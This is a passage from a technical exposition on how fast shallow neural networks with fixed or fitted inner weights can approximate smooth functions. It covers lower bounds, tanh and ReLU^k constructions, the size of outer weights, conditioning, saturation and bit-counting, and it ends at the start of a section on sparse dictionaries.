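The Kolmogorov width does not cover networks with fitted inner weights, but a theorem that DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 covers those whose weights change continuously with the target. It applies to any method that summarises each target by D numbers, which change continuously with the target, and then computes an approximation from those numbers by any rule. The method's worst-case error over functions with s derivatives is at least a constant times D^(−s/d). A network with K units has D = (d + 2)K weights, so the lower bound is again of order K^(−s/d).

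Pinkus gives the proof, which uses the topological fact that every continuous map from a sphere in D + 1 dimensions to lists of D numbers sends some pair of opposite points to the same list. For D = 1 the sphere is a circle, and the fact implies, for example, that there are always two opposite points on the equator with the same temperature.

To get the sphere, we divide the cube into at least D + 1 small cubes and put a smooth bump in each, as in the argument for the Kolmogorov width. The combinations of D + 1 of these bumps that have a fixed size r form a sphere. If r is of order D^(−s/d), their derivatives are small enough for all of them to belong to the class. By the topological fact, some combination f has the same D numbers as −f, so the method must return the same approximation for both. Since f and −f are 2r apart, that approximation is at least r away from one of them.

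The theorem of DeVore and colleagues applies to the methods used in practice only if they are continuous. Geuchen and Voigtlaender consider this assumption natural, since gradient descent updates the weights by continuous operations on values of the target. Pinkus is more cautious and notes that some iterative methods need not be continuous. Geuchen and Voigtlaender also discuss a 1999 result of Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt that the best network of a given size does not depend continuously on the target. The theorem therefore leaves open how well the best network approximates the target.

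For the logistic function, Maiorov and Meir (2000), in *On the near optimality of the stochastic approximation of smooth functions*, closed the question almost completely. Whatever inner weights one picks for each target, and however discontinuously, the worst-case error of a K-unit logistic network is at least a constant times

(K log K)^(−s/d).

Their proof counts the patterns of positive and negative outputs that the network can produce on a grid of M points in the cube. After a change of variables, the output at each grid point is a ratio of two polynomials in the network's (d + 2)K parameters. Known results limit the number of sign patterns that M such ratios can produce to roughly M raised to a power proportional to K. There are 2^M possible patterns, which is far more once M exceeds a constant times K log K. Some pattern therefore differs from every pattern the network can produce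 in at least a fixed fraction of the signs. A target in the class can have a bump of height M^(−s/d) at each grid point, pointing up or down according to that pattern, and the network misses this target by about M^(−s/d).

Fitting the inner weights can thus reduce the worst-case error of a logistic network by a factor of at most (log K)^(s/d), ignoring constants. For K = 19,000 units, d = 10 inputs and s = 2 derivatives, that factor is about 1.6.

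### A sigmoid that beats the rate

No such bound holds for every activation function. In 1999 Maiorov and Pinkus constructed one that is infinitely differentiable, strictly increasing from 0 to 1, and allows an error of order K^(−s/(d−1)). Pinkus reproduces the construction in his survey.

The construction starts from a countable list of functions u₁, u₂, … on [−1, 1] that comes arbitrarily close to every continuous function, for instance all polynomials with rational coefficients. On the interval from 4m to 4m + 2, the activation is a straight line plus a multiple of u_m small enough to keep the activation increasing. A unit with bias 4m + 1 and a suitable direction then contains u_m, and two more units remove the straight line, so the choice of bias determines which function from the list is used. A network with K + d + 1 units can therefore approximate any sum of K functions that each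 vary along a single direction. About k^(d−1) such functions are enough for all polynomials of total degree k, which explains the exponent d − 1.

With two inputs and two derivatives, 100 units would have an error of order 0.0001 instead of 0.01. With ten inputs the improvement nearly vanishes: at 19,000 units, the two rates give errors of order 0.11 and 0.14. This does not contradict DeVore and colleagues, because a slight change in the target can move a bias to a distant entry of the list. It also does not help a fixed-basis network, because the Kolmogorov width applies to such a network for any activation. Pinkus describes these activation functions as "unacceptably complex", and nobody would use them for fitting. However, they show that smoothness and monotonicity of σ are not enough to prove a lower bound like that of Maiorov and Meir, whose argument depends on the formula of the logistic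 function.

Constants are the other weak point of all these rates. They can be so large that smoothness doesn't make up for having many inputs, even though the exponent s/d suggests that enough of it would. Geuchen and Voigtlaender consider functions of d inputs whose partial derivatives of every order are bounded by 1, so s can be arbitrarily large. They show that any method with at most 2^d − 1 parameters that depend continuously on the function has a worst-case error of at least 1 on this class, which is no better than predicting zero everywhere. This threshold is 1,023 parameters for ten inputs and about a billion for thirty.

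### How small the step has to be

The proof of the rate only needs some sufficiently small h. Li and colleagues worked out what size the argument guarantees. One requirement is mild: h must be at most of order 1/(md), so that the arguments of the units stay inside the interval where σ is smooth. The other comes from the error of the finite differences. High differences magnify that error, and so do the large coefficients of Chebyshev polynomials written out in powers of x. For one input and an analytic activation, the resulting safe step is of order

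m^(−q) / √((2m + 2)!),

where q depends on s and on how the error is measured, and a further shrinking factor appears if σ is analytic only close to b. The factorial makes the step fall like e^(−m log m), faster than any geometric sequence.

The table shows the factor 1/√((2m + 2)!) for logistic units with b = 1, with everything else set to 1. Its last column gives the highest power of x that a computer can still extract from the units. When σ(b + jhx) is expanded in powers of x, the term of degree k has size at most (mh)^k |σ^(k)(b)|/k!, and double precision loses every term below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷.

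| m | Units | Intended degree | Safe step | Highest degree left in double precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.037 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 | 10 | 0.000046 | 3 |
| 10 | 21 | 20 | 0.00000000003 | 1 |

With 21 units at the safe step, each unit is a straight line to within rounding error. A least-squares fit would return a straight line plus rounding noise instead of the polynomial of degree 20 that the theorem guarantees.

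Part of the difficulty is common to other constructions. In his 1996 report, Mhaskar mentions a proof that the outer weights of any network whose activation is smoother than its target must grow without bound as the error goes to zero. That proof does not show that the growth must be factorial, and neither does the estimate by Li and colleagues. They bound the finite-difference error from above to derive a step size that is sufficient for reaching the rate, and they point out that it is not necessary. Least squares does not need the finite-difference weights. It finds the best function in the span, which may be accurate at much larger steps, and Li and colleagues prove that units with inner parameters spread over fixed intervals reach K^(−s/d).

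## Tanh networks with prescribed or randomly drawn inner weights

With one input, Li and colleagues replace Mhaskar's tightly clustered units with

tanh(x − b_0), tanh(x − b_1), …, tanh(x − b_m).

All inner weights equal 1, and the biases fill a fixed interval as m grows. Any bounded interval works if the biases are spaced like Chebyshev points, which are the cosines of m + 1 angles spread roughly evenly between 0 and π, rescaled to the interval. Neighbouring points are about 1/m apart in the middle and about 1/m² apart at the ends. For every target with s derivatives on a bounded interval, some choice of outer weights gives an error of order m^(−s).

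### Reading off the powers without a small step

The proof first uses the identity tanh(x − b) = (e^(2x) − e^(2b))/(e^(2x) + e^(2b)). With the change of variable t = 1/(e^(2b_0) + e^(2x)), every unit becomes a ratio of linear functions of t. Subtracting the first unit from the others and dividing out a common factor leaves the functions 1/(1 + wt), with one value of w for each bias. These values again have Chebyshev-like spacing on a fixed interval that starts at 0.

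The power series of 1/(1 + wt) is 1 − wt + w²t² − …, so t^k is the coefficient of w^k, up to sign. Mhaskar's method would extract it with a finite difference near w = 0. Li and colleagues instead fit one polynomial in w to the values at all the available w and take its coefficient of w^k, which is a weighted sum of units. Because 1/(1 + wt) is analytic in w, the error of this fit shrinks geometrically as m grows, and the points never have to move closer to 0.

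The error in recovering the kth power grows geometrically with k, so the method works only up to a power that is a small fixed fraction of m. This is enough for the rate, because polynomials of degree m/20, for example, still approximate the target with an error of order m^(−s), although the constant is 20^s times larger.

A similar proof, with varying inner weights and one fixed bias, covers other analytic activations whose power series coefficients at 0 shrink no faster than geometrically. This excludes the error function erf, whose coefficients shrink faster. As in Mhaskar's construction, a bias of 0 does not work for tanh, but qπ/2 does for every rational q except 0, 1 and −1.

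### From one input to d inputs

With d inputs, Li and colleagues spread about m^(d−1) directions ω evenly over the unit sphere and combine each with all m + 1 biases b. This gives K ≈ m^d units of the form tanh(ω·x − b), so m is about K^(1/d).

The argument uses a formula that also underlies X-ray tomography. A function of d inputs is an average, over all directions ω, of profiles, which are functions that vary only along ω. Integrating the target over the planes perpendicular to ω and then, roughly speaking, differentiating the result d − 1 times gives the profile for ω. The integration adds (d − 1)/2 derivatives and the differentiation removes d − 1, so if the target has s derivatives, its profiles have only s − (d − 1)/2.

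The one-input theorem gives an approximation of the profiles with an error of order m^(−(s − (d−1)/2)). The remaining error oscillates quickly, and averaging over directions shrinks it by another factor of m^(−(d−1)/2), so the total error is of order m^(−s), or K^(−s/d). Petrushev proved this step in 1998 for one family of directions, and Li and colleagues extend it to every evenly spread family.

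The step requires s > (d − 1)/2, which is 4.5 for ten inputs, so it does not cover a ten-input target with two derivatives. For such a target f, Li and colleagues substitute a smoother function g that has ρ > 4.5 derivatives and lies within m^(−s) of f. The order-ρ derivatives of g can be as large as m^(ρ−s). The network approximates g with an error of order m^(−ρ) · m^(ρ−s) = m^(−s), so the total error is also of order m^(−s). The argument works for every s > 0.

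### Bounded inner weights require huge outer weights

Li and colleagues give no bound on the outer weights and leave the conditioning of their units as an open question. A lower bound on these weights can be derived from the Kolmogorov width in three steps, using known facts. *Analytic Regularity and Approximation Limits of Coefficient-Constrained Shallow Networks* (2026) contains the first two steps for one input.

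Tanh u is analytic for complex u with |Im u| < π/2, and its nearest poles are at ±iπ/2. If the inner weights stay in a bounded set, all units are therefore analytic for complex inputs within some fixed distance of the cube. Polynomials of degree n in each input then approximate every unit with an error of at most Cρ^(−n), where C and ρ > 1 are the same for all units.

Let P be the sum of the absolute values of the outer weights. The whole network lies within PCρ^(−n) of a polynomial of degree n in each input.

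These polynomials form a linear space of dimension (n + 1)^d, so some target with s derivatives is at least cn^(−s) away from all of them. If the network comes within K^(−s/d) of every target in the class, then

PCρ^(−n) + K^(−s/d) ≥ cn^(−s).

Choose n = aK^(1/d), with a small enough that the right-hand side is at least 2K^(−s/d). The result is

P ≥ K^(−s/d) ρ^(aK^(1/d)) / C,

so P grows exponentially in K^(1/d). The argument uses K only to describe the accuracy. Adding more units therefore doesn't help, and neither does fitting the inner weights, as long as they stay in the bounded set. Analytic targets escape the bound, because polynomials approximate them much better than n^(−s).

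For units tanh(x − b) on [−1, 1], ρ is 3.43 and C is about 1, so polynomials of degree 140 approximate each unit to within about 10^(−75). By a classical result of Bernstein, the best polynomial of degree n has an error of about 0.28/n in approximating |x|, which is 0.002 for degree 140. By the theorem of Li and colleagues, a network within 0.001 of |x| exists, but the absolute values of its outer weights must therefore add up to at least 10^72.

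It is unusable in double precision, because each of these units equals a polynomial of degree 30 to within rounding error. Units beyond about the thirtieth add only rounding noise, so the fit to |x| stalls at an error of about 0.009. This may not matter much in noisy regression with one input, where the best number of units is only about 16 for a million observations and a regression function with two derivatives.

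Two studies of networks for solving differential equations describe the same problem through the singular values of the matrix of unit values, which show how many independent combinations of the units have a noticeable size. Ming and Yu (2025) found in *Spectral convergence of random feature method in one dimension* that, with one input, the singular values of tanh units fall exponentially if the largest inner weight times the radius of the interval is below π/2. *Spectral Convergence of Random Feature Method in Multiple Dimensions* (2026) extends the analysis to several inputs and shows that smoother activations make the singular values fall faster.

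The lower bound also applies to Mhaskar's network with logistic units, because its inner weights stay in a bounded set too. Its outer weights must therefore grow at least exponentially in K^(1/d), whatever step it uses. For one input, tracing the weights through the proof of Li and colleagues gives an upper bound on their size that is also exponential in m. The finite-difference weights at Mhaskar's safe step grow faster than any exponential. Spreading the biases reduces this growth to exponential.

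### Units that sharpen as the network grows

Exponentially large weights can be avoided only if the inner weights grow. A unit tanh((ω·x − b)/ε) rises from −1 to 1 over a distance of a few ε, and its inner weight has length 1/ε. It extends analytically to complex inputs only up to a distance of about πε/2, so ρ^(−n) is about e^(−πεn/2). With n proportional to m, the lower bound on P is a power of m if ε is of order (log m)/m. If ε shrinks more slowly, P must grow faster than any power of m.

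Fu and Wang use this width, setting ε = A(log m)/m for tanh and logistic units, where A is a constant. For erf they use √(A log m)/m, which follows from a similar calculation. With two inputs, 10,000 units and A = 1, m is 100, ε is about 0.046 and the inner weights have length about 22.

Their construction first removes all frequencies above about m from the target, which introduces an error of order m^(−s). They then write the result as an average of profiles over all directions, as in the tomography formula, and build each profile from steps tanh((t − b)/ε) with different b. The slope of each step is a bump of width about ε, so the slope of a weighted sum of steps is the weights, as a function of b, convolved with this bump.

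Smearing multiplies a wave of frequency τ by a factor proportional to ετ/sinh(πετ/2). The factor is never zero, but it falls roughly like e^(−πε|τ|/2). Fu and Wang compensate by dividing each wave by its factor before smearing. The highest frequency is 2m, so the division magnifies the weights by at most about e^(πεm), which equals m^(πA) at their width. If ε stayed fixed, the magnification would be exponential in m, as the lower bound requires.

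This representation uses a continuum of steps, but a network has only finitely many, so Fu and Wang replace the integral over b with a sum over a grid of spacing κ/m, where κ is below π/2. On this grid, a wave of frequency τ takes the same values as one of frequency τ + 2πm/κ, so the sum also produces spurious waves at these higher frequencies. The smearing suppresses them to about m^(−πA(π/κ − 2)) times the size of the wanted waves, which is negligible for large enough A. This is why ε cannot be as small as 1/m, since the steps would then be about as narrow as the gaps between them and the sum would look like a staircase.

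The directions form a spherical design, a set of points on the sphere over which every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average as over the whole sphere. About m^(d−1) points are enough. With about m^d units in total, the error is of order K^(−s/d). If the error also includes derivatives of the target up to order j, it is of order K^(−(s−j)/d), and the same network achieves this for every j up to s.

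The outer weights grow at most like a power of m, but the power can be large. Fu and Wang require πA(π/κ − 2) to exceed 2s + 2d + 3. For two inputs and two derivatives with κ = π/4, this means πA > 5.5. The magnification m^(πA) is then at least 10^11 for m = 100. A grid three times as fine lowers the requirement to πA > 1.1 and the magnification to about 160. Fu and Wang say their bound on the weights is not sharp, and they give no single value for the power.

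### Drawing the directions and biases at random

In early 2026, Mao, Xu and Xu were still investigating whether prescribed inner weights could match randomly drawn ones, in *Solving High-Dimensional PDEs Using Linearized Neural Networks*. For sharpening units, Fu and Wang prove the same exponent for both, with a logarithmic loss for random draws.

They draw K pairs of a direction and a bias independently. Any distribution will do if its density stays above some positive constant over the whole sphere and the whole interval of biases. The width ε is not random and still follows the formula. With probability at least 1 − p, the error is at most of order

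(K/log(K/p))^(−s/d).

The probability concerns only the draw of the units. A successful draw therefore works for all targets with s derivatives at once.

The logarithm arises because the random points must leave no gaps. In the proof, they must be able to replace an integral over all directions and biases exactly, for every function in a space of dimension about m^d. This is like throwing balls at m^d boxes until none is empty, which takes about m^d log(m^d) throws. With ten inputs, s = 2, 19,000 units and p = 0.01, the effective number of units is about 1,300, which raises the error by a factor of 1.7 if all constants are set to 1. With two inputs and 100 units, the factor is 9.

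The theorem does not cover the simpler practice of drawing inner weights from a distribution that stays the same as the network grows. If that distribution has bounded support, the exponential lower bound applies to every draw.

### Slopes in the experiments

Fu and Wang tested the rates on random Fourier series without noise. They chose coefficients that decay at the borderline rate for s derivatives and fitted the outer weights by least squares to function values only. The table gives the slope at which the error fell with network size on log-log axes, with the predicted slope in brackets. For random units, they measured size by K divided by the logarithm.

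| Inputs | Error counts derivatives up to | Units | Smoothness s | Slope (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | tanh, prescribed | 2, 4, 6 | 1.17 (1), 2.16 (2), 3.19 (3) |
| 2 | none | tanh, random | 2, 4, 6 | 0.86 (1), 1.79 (2), 2.82 (3) |
| 2 | order 1 | erf, random | 2, 4, 6 | 0.66 (0.5), 1.59 (1.5), 2.66 (2.5) |
| 2 | order 2 | erf, random | 3, 4, 6 | 0.65 (0.5), 1.03 (1), 2.12 (2) |
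| 3 | none | erf, prescribed | 2, 4, 6 | 0.75 (0.67), 1.44 (1.33), 2.02 (2) |
| 10 | none | erf, random | 2, 5, 10, 20 | 0.37 (0.2), 0.68 (0.5), 1.00 (1), 1.96 (2) |

With two and three inputs the slopes are close to the predictions, though those of the random tanh networks fall a little short. For three inputs, Fu and Wang doubled the width of the units to reduce the effects of small network size. The results for ten inputs are weaker evidence. Doubling m there takes about a thousand times as many units, so the experiments cover only a narrow range of m, and at s = 2 the measured slope is almost twice the predicted one. The targets are also finite sums of waves, which have derivatives of every order, so the error must eventually fall faster than predicted.

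### Localized units with an explicit weight bound

For three or more inputs, the spherical designs come from an existence theorem that does not give the locations of the points. *Fully Deterministic Shallow Neural Networks with Localized Activations* (Bi and Deng, October 2026) gives formulas for all the inner weights. For two inputs, the weight directions are equally spaced on a circle. Each further input uses the nodes of a standard integration rule and multiplies the number of directions by about m.

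Bi and Deng also change the activation to a hump that decays on both sides, either the Gaussian e^(−u²) or the difference tanh(u + 1) − tanh(u − 1). A sharp sigmoid whose step lies far from the data is nearly constant on the data, so several such units are nearly redundant. A hump far from the data is nearly zero there, so they keep only humps centred inside the domain or just beyond its edge, within a margin that shrinks as m grows. A network of K tanh differences is an ordinary tanh network with 2K units in which the two outer weights of each pair are negatives of each other.

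For the tanh difference, the smearing factor is zero at frequencies where a whole number of periods fits between the two shifted steps, because the steps cancel those waves. Since dividing by the factor is impossible there, Bi and Deng delete narrow bands around these frequencies from the target and show that this adds an error of only order m^(−s).

The networks reach the rate K^(−s/d) for every s above 0, including the corresponding rates for derivatives. The sum of the absolute outer weights is at most a constant times m^P, where

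- P = max(1, d/2 + 5/4 − s) for the Gaussian,
- P = max(1, d/2 + 3/2 + π/2 − s) for the tanh difference.

With two inputs and two derivatives, P is 1 for the Gaussian and about 2.07 for the tanh difference. With ten inputs and two derivatives, P is 4.25 and 6.07, respectively. Since m is about K^(1/d), the corresponding bounds for 19,000 units are about 66 and 400 if all constants are 1. More smoothness makes the weights smaller until P reaches 1.

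Moderate outer weights do not guarantee that the units are well-conditioned. *Fully Deterministic Shallow Neural Networks with Localized Activations* (2026), a companion paper with the same main title, gives upper bounds on the condition number, which measures how much the fit can magnify errors in the data. The bounds grow exponentially in m for two inputs and in m log m for three or more, but the actual condition numbers may be much smaller.

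An accurate fit is possible even when the conditioning is bad. A truncated singular value decomposition is a form of least squares that discards every combination of units whose size, relative to the largest, is below a threshold. If a good network with moderate outer weights exists, discarding these combinations changes it very little. Bi and Deng prove that the fit keeps the rate if the threshold is at most about

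m^(−(s + P + (d−1)/2)),

up to a logarithmic factor. For Gaussian units with two inputs, s = 2 and m = 100, this is about 10^(−7), which is easy in double precision. For s = 6 it is about 10^(−15), close to the limit. For units with bounded inner weights, exponentially large outer weights would require an exponentially small threshold.

Bi and Deng used a threshold of 10^(−15) and tested networks with two and three inputs on the same kind of target as Fu and Wang. All twelve measured slopes were above their predicted values. For Gaussian units with two inputs, the slopes were 1.17, 2.13 and 3.12, against predictions of 1, 2 and 3. At s = 6, the largest of these networks had a relative error of about 10^(−7).

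## Powers of ReLU, where limited smoothness of the activation caps the rate

Tanh and logistic units have derivatives of every order. The most common activation function in deep learning, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, does not. It is max(0, t), and this section covers its powers,

σ_k(t) = max(0, t)^k, with k a whole number.

For k = 1, a unit is zero on one side of the hyperplane w·x + b = 0 and linear on the other, with a crease between them. For larger k the crease is gentler, but the k-th derivative still jumps there. Sobolev smoothness s can also be fractional, and it then describes how fast a function's high-frequency waves shrink. According to *Convergence of Least Squares Methods for PDEs on R^d* (2026), a unit with activation σ_k has smoothness s only for s < k + 1/2, so a ReLU unit has just under one and a half derivatives. *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k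 neural networks* (2023) points out that Mhaskar's theorem does not cover these units. Fixed units of this kind still reach the rate K^(−s/d), but only up to a certain s.

### Inner weights as points on a sphere

The powers of ReLU are homogeneous, meaning that σ_k(λt) = λ^k σ_k(t) for every λ > 0. Scaling w and b by λ therefore multiplies the unit by λ^k, which the outer weight can absorb. So we can scale (w, b) to length 1 and treat it as a point θ on the unit sphere in d + 1 dimensions (an ordinary sphere when d = 2). A tanh unit also has a steepness, which no outer weight can absorb, because tanh(λu) is not a multiple of tanh(u). Li and colleagues give this as the reason results for tanh on the sphere do not carry over to general domains.

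The inputs can move to the same sphere. Write x̃ for the list (x, 1), so that w·x + b = θ·x̃, and let η be x̃ divided by its length |x̃|. By homogeneity,

σ_k(θ·x̃) = |x̃|^k σ_k(θ·η).

After we divide the target by |x̃|^k, we need to approximate a function of η on part of the sphere with units that depend only on the angle between θ and η. Spherical harmonics are the sphere's version of sines and cosines, and their degree m corresponds to frequency. Averaging the units over all θ with a weight function ψ(θ) multiplies each harmonic in ψ by a number that depends only on m. For large m, this number is zero for every other degree and of order m^(−(d+2k+1)/2) for the rest.

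Liu, Mao and Xu (2025), in *Integral Representations of Sobolev Spaces via ReLU^k Activation Function*, used this to prove that a function f has (d+2k+1)/2 square-integrable derivatives if and only if

f(x) = ∫ σ_k(θ·x̃) ψ(θ) dθ

for some square-integrable ψ. Recovering ψ from f means multiplying the harmonics of degree m by about m^((d+2k+1)/2), and the result is square-integrable exactly when f has that many derivatives. The missing degrees do no harm. The inputs fill only part of the sphere, so one can extend the target to the opposite side with the sign that removes those degrees.

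With one input and k = 1, the formula is close to a familiar one. For x between 0 and 1, Taylor's theorem gives

f(x) = f(0) + f′(0)x + ∫ max(0, x − b) f″(b) db, with b running from 0 to 1.

For ReLU in one dimension (d = k = 1), the weight on the unit with its kink at b is f″(b). This weight is square-integrable if f has two derivatives in L², which matches the formula (d+2k+1)/2 = 2.

### Evenly spread units

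A fixed-basis network replaces the integral with a sum over K points θ_j. Let h be the largest distance from any point of the sphere to the nearest θ_j. Liu and colleagues prove that the error is at most of order h^s for every s up to (d+2k+1)/2. If the points are evenly spread, h is of order K^(−1/d), so the error is at most of order K^(−s/d).

The outer weights come from an integration rule on the points θ_j that is exact for polynomials up to degree about 1/h. The network therefore matches the target's harmonics exactly up to that degree. The error consists of the target's higher harmonics and some spurious ones from the units, both of order h^s.

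The outer weights stay moderate, unlike those of tanh units with bounded inner weights. At s = (d+2k+1)/2, the sum of the absolute outer weights has a bound that does not depend on K. For rougher targets, the bound grows like K^(((d+2k+1)/2 − s)/d). With ten inputs, ReLU units (k = 1), s = 2 and K = 19,000, the bound is about 84 if all constants are 1.

Almost all units should have creases that cross the domain. A unit whose crease misses the domain is either zero there or a polynomial of degree k, and a few units are enough to represent all such polynomials (three for k = 1 and two inputs).

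The θ_j can also be drawn uniformly at random from the sphere. With probability at least 1 − p, the rate then holds with K/log(K/p) in place of K. Because steepness plays no role, the distribution can stay the same as the network grows, whereas random tanh units must become steeper. Liu and colleagues conclude that random units work because they are nearly evenly spread, and that evenly spaced points are preferable in theory because they avoid the logarithmic factor.

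*Divergence-free Linearized Neural Networks* (He, Liu and Tian, 2026) extends the theorem to velocity fields of incompressible fluids, which must have zero divergence everywhere. In experiments with two and three inputs, the errors fell broadly as predicted.

### The kernel space of the units

A kernel is a function of two inputs that measures how similar they are. The kernel of these units is κ(x, y) = ∫ σ_k(θ·x̃) σ_k(θ·ỹ) dθ, which is large when many units are active at both x and y. Its associated function space consists of all weighted averages of units with a square-integrable ψ, and the squared size of a function is the smallest ∫ψ² that produces it. By the theorem of Liu and colleagues, this is the Sobolev space with (d+2k+1)/2 derivatives. In ridge regression with many evenly spread units, penalising the squared outer weights approximately penalises ∫ψ², and therefore the derivatives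 of the fitted function up to order (d+2k+1)/2. With one input and ReLU units the order is two, as in the cubic smoothing spline, a standard smoother that penalises the squared second derivative. As K grows, the fit approaches kernel ridge regression with κ, which requires no units. A single unit has smoothness below k + 1/2, so it does not belong to the space.

### Saturation

For ReLU units with two inputs, (d+2k+1)/2 is 2.5, and a target with six derivatives gets the same rate, K^(−1.25), as a target with 2.5. Mao and Xu (2025), in *Configuration-Dependent Lower Bounds for Approximation by Shallow ReLU^k Networks on the Sphere*, proved that this limit comes from the units, not from the proof of the rate. For targets on the sphere and evenly spread units, the error cannot fall faster than K^(−(d+2k+1)/(2d)) for any nonzero target with more than (d+2k+1)/2 derivatives. Approximation theorists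 call such a limit saturation. It is stricter than a bound based on the Kolmogorov width, which concerns the worst target in a class, because it applies to every nonzero target this smooth once K is large enough.

The reason is that the creases leave something behind. Suppose a network is close to a smooth target of size 1.

- Its output is at most a constant times the sum of the absolute outer weights, so this sum cannot be much below 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the squared outer weights is then at least of order 1/K.
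- A crease contains waves of every frequency. The part of a unit above frequency N has a squared size of order N^(−(2k+1)).
- If the creases are at least about 1/N apart, these parts hardly overlap and cannot cancel, so their squared sizes add up to at least order N^(−(2k+1))/K.

If the units are evenly spread, N can be of order K^(1/d), which makes the total K^(−(d+2k+1)/d). A target with more than (d+2k+1)/2 derivatives contains less than this above frequency N, so nearly all of the total is error. The square root of the total, K^(−(d+2k+1)/(2d)), is the rate in the theorem.

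The argument requires the creases to be separate. Two units with opposite θ share a crease, and their difference, max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t, is exactly linear. The lower bound of Mao and Xu accounts for this by shrinking to zero as two units approach the same crease.

The table compares ReLU units with units that have no cap, for two inputs and all constants set to 1.

| Smoothness s | ReLU, K = 100 | ReLU, K = 10,000 | No cap, K = 100 | No cap, K = 10,000 |
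|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 2.5 | 0.0032 | 0.00001 | 0.0032 | 0.00001 |
| 4 | 0.0032 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 10^(−8) |
| 6 | 0.0032 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 10^(−12) |

The cap matters less in noisy regression. With a million observations, the best number of ReLU units for a target with six derivatives is about 52, and each of the two error terms is about 0.00005. Without the cap, about 7 units would be enough, and each term would be about 0.000007. The cap also rises with the number of inputs. For ReLU with ten inputs it is 6.5 derivatives, which is more smoothness than most users would assume.

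Liu, Mao and Xu (2026), in *Geometry-Dependent Approximation and Stability Properties of Shallow ReLU^k Networks*, extended the lower bound to bounded domains. Their bound is on the error over the whole domain, so it does not rule out a faster rate far from the boundary.

An observed error rate is weak evidence about the smoothness of a target. If the target is one of the fixed ReLU units, the error is zero, although the target has fewer than 1.5 derivatives. *Parameter Bounds and Inverse Approximation for Linearized ReLU^k Networks on the Sphere* (2026) rules out such cases by requiring either bounded outer weights or the same rate on a second set of units well separated from the first.

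### Higher powers, finite elements and tanh

Raising k by one raises the cap by one derivative but worsens the conditioning. Liu and colleagues show that for evenly spread units, multiplied by a smooth function that fades out near the boundary, the condition number of the matrix of average products grows like K^((d+2k+1)/d), the inverse square of the best possible error. With two inputs and 10,000 units, it is about 10^10 for k = 1 and about 10^18 for k = 3, and the second value is too large for double precision.

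Finite elements, used to solve differential equations, also consist of polynomial pieces of degree k, but their rate stops improving with the target's smoothness earlier, at K^(−(k+1)/d). With ten inputs, 19,000 units and a target with 6.5 derivatives, piecewise linear elements have an error of about 0.14, compared with 0.0017 for ReLU units. Each finite element covers only a small cell, while the crease of a ReLU unit runs across the whole domain and crosses all the others. With two inputs, 100 creases can divide the domain into 5,051 pieces.

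Tanh does not cap the rate because it has no crease. Its waves shrink exponentially with frequency, so the leftover shrinks faster than any fixed power of K, and the tanh networks of the previous section reach K^(−s/d) for every s. The leftover that caps ReLU's rate also keeps neighbouring ReLU units distinguishable, so their conditioning worsens only like a power of K.

Fitting the inner weights raises the cap on the rate but does not remove it. Mao and Xu cite a special setting in which fitted networks reach K^(−(k+1)) for very smooth targets. For ReLU and two inputs, this is K^(−2), compared with K^(−1.25) for fixed inner weights. According to *Approximation Rates of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025), Siegel and Xu showed that the rate for fitted networks also stops improving once the target is smooth enough. It is not known whether every smooth target runs into a limit, as it does with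 fixed units. In regression, *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (Yang and Zhou, 2023) proves that fitted ReLU networks with a limit on the size of their weights reach Stone's rate, up to a logarithm, for s < (d+3)/2, the same threshold as for fixed ReLU units. Adding layers is another way to benefit from more smoothness.

### Counting bits instead of units

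All these rates measure a network by its number of units or weights. That measure can mislead, because a single weight can hold any amount of information if it has enough digits. Three numbers are enough to approximate every continuous function on [0, 1] as closely as desired, with the formula

θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, use this example to argue for counting bits.

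B bits can encode at most 2^B different functions, so the best possible worst-case error over a class is the smallest radius at which 2^B balls cover the class. A theorem of Birman and Solomyak shows that this error is of order B^(−s/d) for functions of d variables with s derivatives bounded on average. The limit holds for every method that stores its approximations in B bits, linear or not.

Fixed-basis networks with evenly spread σ_k units come within a logarithm of it. For targets with (d+2k+1)/2 derivatives, Mao and Xu find an error of order (B/log B)^(−(d+2k+1)/(2d)). The outer weights are bounded, so each needs only about

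(3/2 + (2k+1)/(2d)) log₂K

bits, plus a constant. For ReLU, two inputs and 10,000 units, this is about 30 bits per weight and 300,000 bits in total. The logarithm is not negligible at this size. With all constants set to 1, the error is 0.00001, about 70 times the limit for that many bits. Polynomials, finite elements and standard kernel methods have the same kind of guarantee, so in bits the network has no advantage over them.

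The network can still exploit smoothness after finite elements have saturated, which Mao and Xu describe as an effect of counting parameters. The network's functions form a richer space, but the entropy of the targets still limits the accuracy per bit. Their phrase "absence of saturation" holds only up to (d+2k+1)/2 derivatives, beyond which the saturation theorem applies.

The same effect is stronger in deep networks. Deep ReLU networks with N parameters can reach the rate N^(−2s/d), twice the usual exponent. But their output is so sensitive to the weights that the available construction uses on the order of N² bits per weight, which weakens the guarantee to B^(−2s/(3d)), where B is the total number of bits. Mao and Xu note that a better construction might need fewer bits, but none can beat B^(−s/d).

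Rates that seem not to depend on the dimension have a similar explanation. A Barron space contains the functions that networks can approximate while the sum of their absolute outer weights stays bounded. The error of networks with K fitted σ_k units on these functions shrinks at a rate of order K^(−1/2−(2k+1)/(2d)), which is faster than K^(−1/2) for any number of inputs d. The space has the same entropy, up to a constant, as the class of functions with (d+2k+1)/2 derivatives. For ReLU, that is 6.5 derivatives with ten inputs and 51.5 with a hundred. The rate hardly depends on d because the space becomes more restrictive as d grows.

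One fixed list of units may not serve both classes equally well, even though their entropy is equal. A Barron space contains every individual unit, including those missing from the list. With two inputs, the theorem for evenly spread ReLU units guarantees a rate of only about K^(−0.75) for a missing unit, while a network that can choose its inner weights reproduces it exactly with one unit.

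## Sparse networks that select a few units from a large dictionary

A fixed list of units gives a poor approximation when the target is a single unit missing from the list. One remedy is to start with a dictionary, a collection of candidate units far too large to use whole, and give nonzero outer weights to only a few units chosen for the target. The dictionary can contain the units σ(w·x + b) for all w and b.

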